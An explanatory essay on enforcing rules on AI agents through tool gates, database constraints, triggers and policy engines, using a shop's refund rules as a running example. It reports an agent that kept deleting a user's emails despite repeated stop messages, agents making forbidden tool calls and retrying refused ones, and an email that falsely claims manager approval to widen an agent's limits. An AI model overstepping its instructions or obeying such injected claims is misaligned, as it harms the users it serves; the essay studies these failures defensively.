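In February 2026, an AI agent seems to have lost an instruction from Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. Yue was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to tidy an email inbox. According to Yue's posts, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction,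 in which the agent's software shortens the earlier conversation to make room. Yue wrote that this step "lost my original instruction".

A screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete everything older than February 15 except emails on a keep list. Over three minutes Yue sent several messages, from "Do not do that" to "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

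Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. The explanation that compaction removed the rule comes from Yue alone, and the screenshot shows the commands but not the compaction. If Yue is right, the rule was no longer in the agent's instructions, so the agent did not work around it. Yu and colleagues measured a different problem, in which models broke policies that were still in the prompt.

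Yue's instruction has the same form as the shop's Rule 3, so a gate could have enforced it by refusing every deletion until Yue approved it on a separate screen. Compaction would not have affected the gate. The stop messages had the same weakness as the original instruction because they were also text for the model to read. A stop button needs to work outside the model, for example by making the gate refuse all further calls.

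### Four small gates for an airline agent

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that an agent can do more of its job with gates than without them. The study used the airline version of τ²-bench, whose tools check little beyond the form of a call. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel a reservation that exists even if the policy forbids it. The tool then reports success, so neither the agent nor an operator reading the transcript sees any sign of a problem. In 78% of the failures with gpt-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had returned an error.

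Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates as short Python functions. Each checks the proposed call against the current database and returns a reason to the agent if it refuses the call. To audit the gates, the team counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the call.

| The gate refuses | Refusals in the audit | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flown segments rule out | 161 | 100% |
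| Changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage changes that misprice or remove bags against the policy | 42 | 5% |
| Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five runs each. A second experiment with 15 fresh runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five runs on 26% of tasks, up from 8% without gates. Most of the improvement came in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked an action, as one would expect if the gates caused it.

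The paper credits almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. Two results support this. The gate was right every time in the audit, and it helped in a task where the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The agents got this task right in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one without them, because the cancellation gate checks the booking rather than the customer's story. The evidence from removing gates one at a time is weaker. In a version with five gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate only slightly, while removing any of the others raised it. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42 and would have been a nuisance at a real airline.

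A stronger model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but with only five runs per task, the true gain could be close to zero. The team didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have helped as much. They also wrote the gates for the same 50 tasks they tested them on, so a company may get worse results on new cases.

Gates did not help in the retail version of τ²-bench. Its tools already check many of the rules and return an error, so the gates repeated existing checks. Success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and most of the drop came from a mistake in a gate that blocked corrected attempts. If the shop's refund function already checks Rule 1, repeating the check in a gate adds little and can introduce mistakes.

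These gates are also fail-open, so if a gate's own code crashes, the call goes ahead. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid extra false blocks. For refunds, the shop might prefer fail-closed gates, which would block the call, since a delayed refund is easier to put right than a wrong one.

### When the data changes before the agent acts

A gate that reads the database and then lets the call run is another check-then-act program. The agent adds a longer delay, because it may look up an order, think, write to the customer and request the refund much later. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies what can go wrong during that delay.

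They used 16 operations from running computer systems, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access, and built them on PostgreSQL. In each trial the agent proposed an action that was right for the data it had seen, and another program could change the data before the write. Some of the changes made the action unsafe, such as the withdrawal of an approval. Others were harmless, such as an update to an audit field. The researchers compared several ways of checking. In the shop's terms, the main ones are:

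- Read the order, check it in the application, then write the refund as a separate step.
- Refuse the refund if the order's version number has changed since the agent read it.
- Put the actual conditions in the statement that writes the refund, as in the `UPDATE` above.

When the researchers forced the change into the gap between check and write, the first method missed every harmful change and produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of all trials, the same rate as with no check. The other two methods, the version check and the condition check, allowed no unsafe writes. But the version check also refused the action after 80% of the harmless changes, while the condition check never refused it after a harmless change. In the shop, a clerk who added a note to the order would raise its version number, and the version check would then block the refund.

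The first method did far better when other programs changed the data at random moments. It allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, while writing with no fresh check allowed them in up to 66% of attempts in one busy setting. A check just before the write closes most of the long gap left by the agent's thinking. The few milliseconds that remain rarely matter by chance, but they could matter a great deal if an attacker chooses the timing.

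The condition check covers only the conditions someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five dangers missing from the list, such as an expired approval, and it let all five through every time. The version check caught the three that had changed the row in question but missed the two that involved changes to other tables. If a shop forgot to list "the order is not under investigation for fraud", the condition check would miss an investigation, and a version check would catch it only if the fraud team recorded it on the order itself.

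Rules that span tables are also harder to protect from races. In one test, the agent deleted a file while another program was adding a reference to it. Adding the condition "no references exist" to the deletion statement worked if the reference was already committed. When the two transactions overlapped, the deletion went wrong in all 100 trials, but it never went wrong when both programs first locked the file's row. Rule 1 needs the same kind of lock if the shop adds up refund rows instead of keeping a running total.

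An approval can also be out of date by the time the write happens. One design checked permission with a separate authorization service and then wrote to the database. If someone withdrew the permission between the two steps, the write still went through. Under Rule 2, a manager could approve a $700 refund, learn that the customer had kept the laptop and withdraw the approval after the check but before the write, and the refund would still go through.

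The version number also has to come from a reliable source. Some designs let the agent copy it into the tool call. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed when it should have failed, which led to unsafe writes in 14.7% of that model's cases. When the surrounding software recorded the number as the agent read the data, there were no unsafe writes. The tests covered only open models with at most 31 billion parameters, and stronger models may well copy numbers more reliably, but keeping the number outside the model adds almost no overhead.

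### SQL that agents write for themselves

Kalumin and Deshpande tested how well models protect data when they write the SQL themselves. They used a database of people and course content and chose six rules that its table definitions didn't contain. For example, no two people may share an email address, even though students and instructors are in separate tables, and no instructor may advise more than five students. For each rule, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra five times each to write the SQL for a specific change, for 60 trials in total.

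When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 answers contained any check. This isn't very surprising, since a human programmer could hardly guess that the limit on students is five. Rules requiring unique email addresses and ID numbers are common, though, so a careful programmer might have asked about those. We learn more about the models from the second round, because its prompt listed all six rules.

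| What the SQL did when the prompt listed the rules | Trials |
|---|---|
| Changed nothing if a rule would be broken, with no error | 40 |
| Checked first and raised an error | 15 |
| Wrote with no check | 4 |
| The model returned nothing | 1 |

The 40 silent answers are safer than no check, but they can mislead. If an agent's refund statement changes no rows and the agent doesn't look at the row count, it may tell the customer that the money is on its way. Several of these answers included a note about this danger but no fix for it.

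Most of the answers that raised errors were open to the race described above. Only one of the 60 used the general solution, serializable transactions with retries. Some used locks, and one locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single row, which would make every other program that writes to those tables wait. Others used locks that work only if every other writer uses them too, but another answer to the same task used none. The SQL also grew longer with the rules. For the rule about ID numbers, its average length rose from 16 words to 153. Kalumin and Deshpande judged the SQL by reading it and didn't run it against competing requests, so they found what could go wrong but not how often it would.

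Their solution is to make such rules efficient enough for the database to enforce. An ordinary unique index covers one table, but a constraint index, which they built as an extension to PostgreSQL, can cover several. For the rule about email addresses, it holds one entry for each address in any of the three tables of people. A transaction that adds a student first locks the address, then looks it up, reserves it and inserts the row. Any other transaction that needs the same address has to wait. If the first transaction commits, the second gets an error, but if the first rolls back, the extension removes the reservation and the second can continue. For the limit on students, the index keeps a count for each instructor.

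In tests with 256 simultaneous clients, the extension was faster than maintaining extra tables, the best existing method that also gave correct results. On a mixed workload, the database handled 52,600 transactions per second with no rules, 44,400 with constraint indexes and 37,100 with the extra tables. The biggest gain, a factor of 2.4, came from limits on how many items each person may contribute to and how many people may contribute to each item. The tests covered uniqueness, references, counts and one rule that ties a person's access rights to their role. They didn't cover sums, so Rule 1 would need further work.

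The constraint index is part of a larger design, most of which the researchers have not built. Its central part, a constraint governor, would keep a register of all the rules and decide how the database handles each one. A rule might be checked after every statement, at commit or some time later. If the check fails, the database might cancel the transaction, set the data aside or only raise an alert. A new rule could start as an alert, so the shop could see which real refunds it would have stopped, and begin blocking only once the results looked right. This trial period matters most for rules that a program has guessed from old code or data, since some of the guesses will be wrong.

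Kalumin and Deshpande also want each refusal to name the broken rule and the values that conflict with it. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues support this. They told four small models that a write had been blocked, in cases where retrying was never safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when the message gave only a version change as the reason and came with a possibly outdated copy of the data. With current data attached, they retried 26.6% of the time. The rate fell to 5.2% when the message also said that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. A message such as "refund refused: $400 already refunded of $600 paid" would therefore probably prevent some repeated requests, but the shop still needs the check to block the rest.

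For now, the prototype works only if every program calls its special functions before changing the data. An agent that sends a plain `INSERT` would bypass the checks, just as it would bypass a Rails validation. Kalumin and Deshpande accept that the checks could also sit in a layer in front of the database if all writes must pass through it. So in the shop, a gate on the refund tool protects the refunds table only if the agent has no other way to write to it.

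## Triggers: rules that act by themselves

A trigger can change data itself, whereas a constraint or a gate blocks a change and leaves the next step to someone else. *Promises and Realities of Active Database Systems* (Simon and Kotz-Dittrich, 1995) also calls triggers event-condition-action rules, after their three parts. If the shop's owner wants to hear about large refunds, the event is a new row in the refunds table, the condition is an amount above $500, and the action is a message to the owner. The programmer who wrote the refund function doesn't need to know that this trigger exists.

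### Refusing a change or repairing it

A trigger can cancel a transaction, as a constraint does, or correct the data. In *Deriving Production Rules for Constraint Maintenance*, Ceri and Widom (1990) showed how to derive such repair rules from declared constraints. They called these production rules, but an event sets off each one, so they are triggers in the sense used here.

Their main example is a database for designing electricity networks, in which every wire must run inside a tube. As with an assertion, software works out which changes could break this constraint, and these become the events: adding a wire, moving a wire's ends, deleting a tube or moving a tube's ends. The condition is a query that looks for wires without a tube. The designer has to write the action, because the constraint doesn't determine which repair makes sense. If someone has deleted a tube, the action deletes the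 wires that were in it, but if someone has added a wire, the action adds a tube.

For the shop's Rule 1, that refunds never exceed payments, the same method would list new refunds, deleted payments, and changes to the amount or order number of either. It would leave out deleted refunds, since removing a positive amount can only lower the refund total.

The action is harder to choose. Suppose a customer has $400 left to claim and the agent requests $500. A trigger could cut the refund to $400, which satisfies Rule 1. But if the agent meant to request $50, this repair pays the customer $350 too much, while a refusal would have exposed the mistake. Repair works well for the tubes because the designer only wants them to fit the wires, but a refund rarely has one obviously right correction.

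Ceri and Widom proved that their rules leave the data satisfying every constraint at the end of each transaction. The proof assumes that each action repairs its constraint and that the rules eventually stop firing.

### A refund that keeps changing

Suppose a customer returns a $100 item from a $300 order, and the shop pays refunds as store credit. Three programmers have each added a sensible trigger:

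| Trigger | Event | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | A refund is added or its amount changes | Adjust the customer's store credit to match |
| Eligibility | A customer's store credit changes | Recalculate what the customer may claim: the item's price plus a loyalty bonus of 10% of the credit |
| Adjustment | The amount the customer may claim changes | Change the refund to that amount |

The customer has no credit at first. The agent records a $100 refund, which raises the credit to $100. The customer may now claim $110, so the refund becomes $110, which raises the credit again. The refund then rises to $111, $111.10 and finally $111.11, where it stops because the next bonus rounds to the same cent.

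If the bonus rate is *b*, each round replaces a refund of *a* dollars with

100 + *b* × *a*.

For any rate *b* below 100%, the refund settles near $100 / (1 − *b*). At 100%, it grows by $100 every round. Rule 1's constraint would reject the change from $300 to $400, and the database would then undo the whole chain of changes, including the valid $100 refund that started it.

A programmer can spot this danger before running anything by drawing a triggering graph. Each trigger is a point, and an arrow runs from one trigger to another if the first one's action includes a change that is an event for the second. Here the arrows run from the credit trigger to the eligibility trigger, then to the adjustment trigger, and back to the credit trigger, forming a cycle.

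If a graph has no cycle, the triggers must terminate, meaning they stop firing. A chain of firings follows the arrows and can never return to an earlier trigger, so it can't be longer than the number of triggers. If there is a cycle, the triggers may or may not terminate. The shop's graph is the same for a 10% bonus, which settles, and a 100% bonus, which doesn't. The test can therefore flag harmless cycles, but it never passes a set of triggers that could loop forever. Ceri and Widom thought the general question of whether a set of triggers terminates was almost certainly undecidable, meaning no program could answer it correctly in every case.

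Ceri and Widom tried the test on their own rules for electricity networks. The graph contained several cycles, most of them clearly harmless. In two cases, though, the rules could have triggered each other forever, which Ceri and Widom had not noticed when they wrote them. The shop owner could remove the cycle in the shop's rules by recalculating eligibility when the customer makes a new complaint, instead of whenever the credit changes.

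### When firing order changes the result

Triggers that always terminate can still give unpredictable results. Suppose two triggers run on each new refund. One adds 10% if the delivery was late, and the other subtracts $10 for return postage. A $100 refund ends up at $100 if the 10% trigger runs first and $99 if the postage trigger runs first.

A set of triggers is confluent if the final data doesn't depend on the order in which they fire. For any starting data *D* and any two permitted firing orders *s*₁ and *s*₂, this requires

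*s*₁(*D*) = *s*₂(*D*).

In 1992, Alexander Aiken, Widom and Joseph Hellerstein published tests for termination and confluence that need only the text of the rules. The confluence test treats two rules that could fire in either order as order-dependent if one could trigger the other, or could change data that the other reads or changes.

This test is conservative too, because it compares the names of tables and columns, not the values the rules produce. If one trigger adds $5 to a refund and another subtracts $10, the result is the same in either order, but the test still reports a problem because both change the amount. Later methods give fewer false warnings by working out how one rule's action affects the data that another rule's condition selects. A programmer can also give the rules a fixed priority, which makes the result predictable but not necessarily right.

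### Where constraints fit into the order

Many databases have both triggers and constraints, so they need a fixed order for running them. Cochrane, Pirahesh and Mattos (1996), in *Integrating Triggers and Declarative Constraints in SQL Database Systems*, proposed one that IBM built into its DB2 database and the SQL standards committee accepted for the next version of the language. For each statement that changes data, the database does the following:

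1. It works out the changes but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It runs the before-triggers, which may adjust the new values or raise an error but may not change other data.
3. It applies the changes.
4. It checks the constraints and makes any repairs that they prescribe, such as deleting rows that depended on a deleted row.
5. It runs the after-triggers, which may change other data. Each of those changes goes through the same five steps.

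An error at any step undoes everything the original statement caused. Cochrane and colleagues chose this order so that an after-trigger never runs on data that breaks a constraint. If the shop queues its emails with an after-trigger, a $700 refund without an approver fails at step 4, so the database queues no email.

A programmer could easily miss the consequences of this order. If someone adds a before-trigger that fills an empty approver column with the name of the manager on duty, it runs before the constraint for Rule 2. The constraint then accepts every large refund, though no manager has approved them. An after-trigger runs too late to repair a change that breaks an ordinary constraint, because the database has already rejected the change. Ceri and Widom's repair rules avoided this problem by running at the end of the transaction.

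### What happened in practice

Simon and Kotz-Dittrich studied how developers used triggers, mainly in banking. Three banks had applications with 150, 200 and 220 triggers. Most triggers did simple jobs such as checking constraints, sending alerts and keeping totals up to date. Project managers and senior developers often avoided triggers because they considered them insecure, unreliable and unpredictable. Developers who wrote the same application with and without triggers found that the version with triggers ran two to four times slower. Database vendors dealt with infinite loops by limiting how many triggers could fire in a chain, which stops a loop but leaves the faulty rules in place.

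Triggers that only notify a person can be as risky as triggers that act. At one bank, a system suggested to traders what they should buy and sell. The traders resented it for about three months, but then came to rely on it so heavily that they stopped checking its suggestions. Simon and Kotz-Dittrich concluded that a wrong suggestion could then do as much damage as a wrong automatic trade. The shop's Rule 2 has the same weakness if a manager gets used to approving whatever the agent proposes.

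In 2000, Ceri, Cochrane and Widom reviewed a decade of experience in *Practical Applications of Triggers and Constraints*. They found that people still used triggers mainly to enforce constraints, including in many cases that didn't look like constraints at first. Performance and the lack of development tools remained problems.

Programmers also complained that triggers hide what a program does. In *The Trouble with Triggers*, Kyte (2008) pointed out that people reviewing code rarely read the triggers it sets off, because these are stored with the table definitions. One team wrote to Kyte, an Oracle employee who answered programmers' questions, about an update to a column of names that reported 1,972 changed rows but seemed to have no effect. The cause wasn't visible in the update's code, because a trigger was overwriting each new name with the person's first and last names.

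Kyte also warned against triggers that send emails, because a rollback can't unsend them. Oracle's database sometimes rolls back a change by itself and starts it again. People usually wrote to Kyte when something had gone wrong, so these cases show how triggers fail but not how often.

### A refusal that a model reads

AgentSpec, a language for limiting agents, uses rules with much the same three parts. Sankar and colleagues write that a developer specifies a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement action. "Trigger" here means only the event, and the predicate is the condition. For the shop's Rule 2, the event would be a request to call the refund tool, the condition an amount above $500, and the action to hold the call until a manager approves it.

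After a refusal, the error message is added to the text the model reads, and the model, rather than code written in advance, chooses what to do next. The model might ask the customer a question, reduce the amount or repeat the same request.

This makes the triggering graph almost useless. The wording of a refusal doesn't determine which call the agent makes next, so a cautious analyst has to draw an arrow from the refusal to every tool the agent has, including the one the gate just refused. That always creates a cycle, so the test can never show that the agent will stop. Confluence fails for a similar reason, since developers often run models with some randomness and the same refusal can then lead to different calls on different runs.

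The gate blocks a forbidden refund no matter how many times the agent requests it, so an endless loop doesn't by itself break the policy. But the permitted calls inside the loop still take effect. If an agent emails the customer before each of ten refused requests, the customer is sent ten emails. As with databases, the usual remedy is a limit. Sankar and colleagues stopped each run in their tests after 240 steps or two hours.

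Some retries are dangerous because the first call may have worked. LeanGuard, the gate that Sankar and colleagues built, records each permitted call just before it runs. If a refund times out and the agent requests it again, the gate blocks the second request while the outcome of the first is unknown.

### Telling the agent why

LeanGuard allows a call only if

(some permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurs while checking).

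The last part makes it fail-closed. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the running code implements the policy's formal meaning for every possible history of calls. The proof doesn't cover what a model will do after a refusal, so they measured that experimentally.

Five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks from τ²-bench three times: once without a gate, once with a gate that returned only a notice that the call had not run, and once with a gate whose notice also identified the broken rule and included a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

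| Model | Runs with a forbidden call, no gate | Tasks completed, no gate | Completed, bare refusals | Completed, explained refusals | Calls blocked, bare | Calls blocked, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10 | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 426 | 383 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 8 | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% | 271 | 144 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3 | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 91 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 88 | 57 |
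| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% | 107 | 73 |
| All | 28 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% | 983 | 719 |

The 28 runs in the first column contain the 33 forbidden calls mentioned earlier, and the runs with the gate contain none. About half of the 33 broke a rule about the order of events, such as the rule that a record must be looked up before it is changed. The true number of forbidden calls is probably much higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether a customer had agreed to a change. In the runs with a gate, LeanGuard stopped 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed.

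An AI judge also compared the runs with the benchmark's original written policy, to provide a measure that doesn't depend on the Lean policy. It found violations in 9.7% of runs without a gate, 5.6% of runs where the gate refused actions without explanation, and 6.5% of runs where it explained its refusals. Some of these findings were mistakes by the judge, and others involved rules that the Lean policy leaves out, such as when to transfer a customer to a person.

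Explaining refusals reduced how often the agents made the same call and were refused again, from 30% of refusals to 22%. The agents also recovered more often, by meeting the missing requirement and then making the call successfully. They did this after 9.1% of explained refusals and 5.5% of unexplained ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02).

The effect on completed tasks is less certain. Bare refusals lowered the overall completion rate by 3.8 percentage points compared with no gate (p = 0.007). Refusals with explanations lowered it by 1.8 points, but that drop could be due to chance, as could the two-point difference between the two kinds of refusal (p = 0.13). The largest model did worse with explanations than with bare refusals, but the explanations were probably not the reason. Its two gated runs had different outcomes on 73 tasks, and on 51 of those the gate refused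 nothing in either run.

The average also doesn't show that completion fell in retail, the setting closest to the shop. With explained refusals, it fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail but rose slightly in the airline and telecom settings. When the researchers repeated 40 retail tasks four times each with the 4B model, completion fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. Part of the cause may be a rule that allowed only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and was involved in 158 refusals.

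Zheng and colleagues had found a much stronger effect on retries, but in their tests a retry was never right, so the agent only had to stop. LeanGuard's 1,613 policy refusals called for several different responses:

| What the agent needed to do | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Use one of its own tools instead of the customer's | 534 |
| Complete an earlier step, such as checking the customer's identity | 298 |
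| Change the values in the call | 252 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy doesn't allow the action | 153 |

A useful refusal therefore makes clear whether any version of the call could succeed. An agent that receives "Refund refused: a manager must approve amounts above $500" can ask for approval, while one that receives "Refund refused: this order is already fully refunded, so do not try again" should stop.

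### Repairing a tool call

LeanGuard also tries the database approach of repairing a change instead of refusing it. A program takes a refused call, tries up to 32 edited versions and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. The policy's author specifies which edits preserve what the user wanted.

Only the 252 refusals caused by wrong values could be repaired in this way, and the program found a repair for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 would have sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The search ran on recordings, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were often right, although an agent that finds the right correction may also be doing better in other ways.

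A refund changed to fit the policy has the same weakness as the trigger that cut $500 to $400. If a customer asks for an $80 refund through PayPal and the policy allows refunds only to the original credit card, switching to that card satisfies the policy. But the customer may have cancelled the card, so the shop's agent should propose the corrected refund and wait for an answer before sending it.

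## Rule engines: matching, choosing and firing rules

A production rule can fire whenever the facts match its condition, without the particular event that a trigger needs. Hillyer (1985), in *A Knowledge-Based Expert Systems Primer and Catalog*, divided a system of such rules into three parts: the rules, a working memory that holds the current facts, and an interpreter that applies the rules to the facts.

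### The match-choose-act cycle

The interpreter repeats three steps:

1. **Match.** Find every rule whose condition the facts satisfy, along with the facts that satisfy it. Programmers call this list the conflict set, although its entries may agree perfectly well and only compete to fire next.
2. **Choose.** Pick one entry from the list, or stop if it is empty.
3. **Act.** Carry out the rule's action, which usually adds, changes or deletes facts, and go back to step 1.

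This is forward chaining, which works from facts to conclusions. Some engines chain backward, which means they start from a goal, such as "pay this refund", look for rules that could achieve it, and check those rules' conditions. Hillyer noted that backward chaining suits diagnosis, where there are few possible answers, while forward chaining suits systems that have to respond to new input, such as the shop's.

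Suppose the owner gives a forward-chaining engine four production rules for faulty goods:

| Name | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | A new request has a fault report and the customer's confirmation | Mark the request "valid" |
| Approve | A valid request is for $500 or less | Mark it "approved" |
| Refer | A valid request is for more than $500 | Mark it "waiting for manager" |
| Pay | A request is approved | Issue the refund and mark the request "paid" |

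A customer asks for $480 back on a faulty coffee machine and has confirmed the refund.

| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule that fires | Request afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | Accept | Valid, $480 |
| 2 | Approve | Approve | Approved, $480 |
| 3 | Pay | Pay | Paid, $480 |

No rule matches in the fourth cycle, so the engine stops. No rule refers to another, but Accept creates the status that Approve needs, and Approve creates the status that Pay needs.

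### A fifth rule

The owner now adds a small benefit for members of the shop's loyalty club:

| Name | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Postage | A valid request comes from a member and does not yet include postage | Add $30 and record that the request includes postage |

If the customer with the coffee machine is a member, both Approve and Postage match in the second cycle. Many engines prefer the rule with the more specific conditions, according to *Conflict resolution*, a page of student notes on production systems. Postage has three conditions and Approve has two, so Postage fires first and raises the request to $510. In the third cycle Refer matches instead of Approve, so the member has to wait for a manager, while a non-member with the same coffee machine gets the money at once.

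The owner did not edit any of the four original rules, and the new one looks harmless on its own. With a different method for choosing which rule fires, Approve would fire first, the request would no longer be "valid", and the member would receive $480 with no postage. These rules lack what Hillyer called additivity, which means that new rules extend a system without disturbing the old ones. Hillyer described additivity as elusive in systems whose rules interact a lot.

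The last condition in Postage keeps the rule from adding $30 more than once. Most engines ignore a rule that has already fired on exactly the same facts, which prevents the simplest endless loops. But a request for $510 is a different fact from a request for $480, so the rule could match again without that condition.

### What Rete stores between cycles

The simplest rule interpreter compares every rule with every fact in every cycle. In *Rete*, Forgy (1982) reported that some systems spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on matching. His algorithm avoids most of this work by storing partial matches and processing only the facts that have changed.

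Before the engine starts, it turns the rules' conditions into a network of small tests. The first tests check one fact at a time, for example whether it is a request and whether its status is "new". Later tests join facts, such as a request and a fault report with the same order number. Each joining point keeps a list of what has reached it from either side. Rules that need the same test, such as "is this request valid?", share it.

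Suppose the shop has 10,000 fault reports on file when the request for the coffee machine arrives. The engine sends the request through the network, finds the fault report for the same order, and stores the pair at the next joining point, to be matched with a confirmation. When the customer confirms an hour later, the engine only has to compare the confirmation with the pairs stored there, without going through the fault reports again. If a fact changes, the engine sends a deletion of the old version through the network, which removes any partial matches that used it, and then sends the new version.

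In the best case, the time for one firing doesn't depend on the number of facts and grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. In the worst case, it grows in proportion to the number of rules. Forgy advised against Rete where most facts change in every cycle, because the engine would spend its time updating stored matches. Rete suits a shop with thousands of orders and a few changes a minute.

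### Rules that the business could own

Rule engines appealed to companies partly because the people who set a policy might be able to write its rules themselves. BRCommunity's *What the Business Rules Group (BRG) Has to Say About Business Rules* traces the group to a 1989 project. Unlike expert systems, the group's early work started from databases and concentrated on rules that people can break. A standard that grew out of this work separates definitional rules, such as "a refund above $500 is a large refund", from behavioral rules, such as "a manager must approve large refunds". Only behavioral rules can be broken, so they need a way to enforce them as well as a way to work out when they apply.

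According to the Business Rules Group's manifesto, rules should come from knowledgeable business people, and a system can start small and become smarter as people add more discriminating rules. Growing a system this way depends on additivity, which the shop owner has just seen fail with five rules.

Martin Fowler's *Rules Engine* (2009) is probably the best-known warning about rule engines. Fowler, a writer on software design, had come across a few companies that used them, and the results seemed poor each time. Business people rarely ended up writing the rules. Developers often told Fowler that a rule system was easy to set up but very hard to maintain, because nobody could follow the order in which the rules ran. Fowler admitted that this was not a statistically valid sample. Fowler advised keeping the number of rules small, limiting or avoiding chaining, and testing with real production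 data, and also suspected that any system with enough rules to need an algorithm like Rete has too many for people to understand.

*Rules are not easy* (2019) argues that rules are code, because they change what a system does, and that their interactions make them harder to write than ordinary code. It adds that people make complicated decisions from experience, which they can't easily put into rules. Even a vendor's manual, Red Hat's *Strong and Loose Coupling*, generally prefers rules that don't trigger one another. It suggests that a rule engine is overkill for a clear chain of logic, which a programmer can write directly. By that standard, the shop should replace its first four rules with a few lines in the refund function.

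Software can at least show the links between rules, as a triggering graph does for triggers. Microsoft's *Forward Chaining of Rules* describes an engine that finds such links automatically. A tool could use them to warn the owner that Postage changes the amount that Approve and Refer depend on.

### The case for separate rules

Keeping rules out of the program makes decisions easier to explain and rules easier to change. The manifesto required a rule system to explain how it reached any conclusion, and an engine can do this by logging each firing. When a member complains about the delay, the log lists Accept, Postage and Refer in that order, with the amounts. The owner can change the limit from $500 to $600 without waiting for a programmer to release a new version of the refund function.

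The best historical example is Digital Equipment's order-checking system, XCON. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, reported that Digital had failed three times to automate this job. They blamed the failures partly on conventional code, which made it hard to see how the pieces interacted or to add new knowledge. The version built from explicit rules eventually handled more than 97% of orders for one family of computers, though its upkeep stayed expensive. This is one project, described by people who built expert systems themselves, so it doesn't prove that rules were the reason for the success. But their complaint about conventional code is almost the same as Fowler's complaint about rules, that many pieces depend on one another in ways that are hard to see.

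### Decision tables

A decision table makes one decision without any chaining. Each row covers a combination of conditions and gives the result:

| Row | Fault report and confirmation | Refund, including postage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One or both missing | Any amount | Ask the customer |
| 2 | Both present | $500 or less | Pay |
| 3 | Both present | More than $500 | Refer to a manager |

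To write the third column's heading, the owner had to decide whether postage counts towards the limit. Under the production rules, the answer had depended on how the engine chose which rule to fire.

Vanthienen, in *The History of Modeling Decisions using Tables (Part 1)*, says such tables have stayed in use because they are compact and easy for people to check for completeness, consistency and correctness. If the owner raises the limit to $600 in row 2 but forgets row 3, a program can report that a $550 refund matches two rows. If the owner changes only row 3, the program can report that a $550 refund matches no row.

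In DMN, a standard for decision tables, whoever writes a table specifies what should happen when rows overlap, meaning that more than one can match the same case. *Semantic DMN* (2018) describes three of the options. Under "unique", rows may not overlap. Under "any", they may overlap if they give the same result, and under "priority", the result with the highest priority is used. The standard describes taking the first matching row as bad practice.

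Decision tables can become large. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, although one row can often cover many of them. Tables also can't handle reasoning that takes an unknown number of steps, such as tracing a refund back through a chain of replacement orders.

### Progent: allow and forbid rules

Many policy engines for agents work more like a decision table than a classic rule engine. They test all the rules against a proposed tool call and return only a decision on that call. A rule can't change an amount or a status that another rule reads, so the engine has no firing order and no loops.

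In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a gate of this kind. Its rules refer only to a tool's name and arguments. The shop's policy for one complaint might allow `issue_refund` when the order number is 73 and the amount is at most $500. As in Cedar, a call is allowed only if it matches an allow rule and no forbid rule.

A new forbid rule can therefore only remove permitted calls, and a new allow rule can only add them. The owner may still write a bad rule, but it can't have an indirect effect like Postage's. The tradeoff is that these rules can't calculate anything, so Progent can refuse a refund that leaves out the postage but can't add the $30.

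An AI model writes the policy from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. This creates an opening for an attacker. If an email to the shop falsely states that a manager has agreed to $700, the model might propose a higher limit. Progent therefore compares the policies before and after each change. Let *A(P)* be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A solver checks whether

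*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*,

where *P′* is the proposed policy. If so, the change permits nothing new and takes effect automatically. Here the solver would find calls that only the new policy allows, such as a $600 refund, so the change would need approval. Comparing two sets of chained production rules would be much harder, because the solver would have to consider every sequence in which they might fire.

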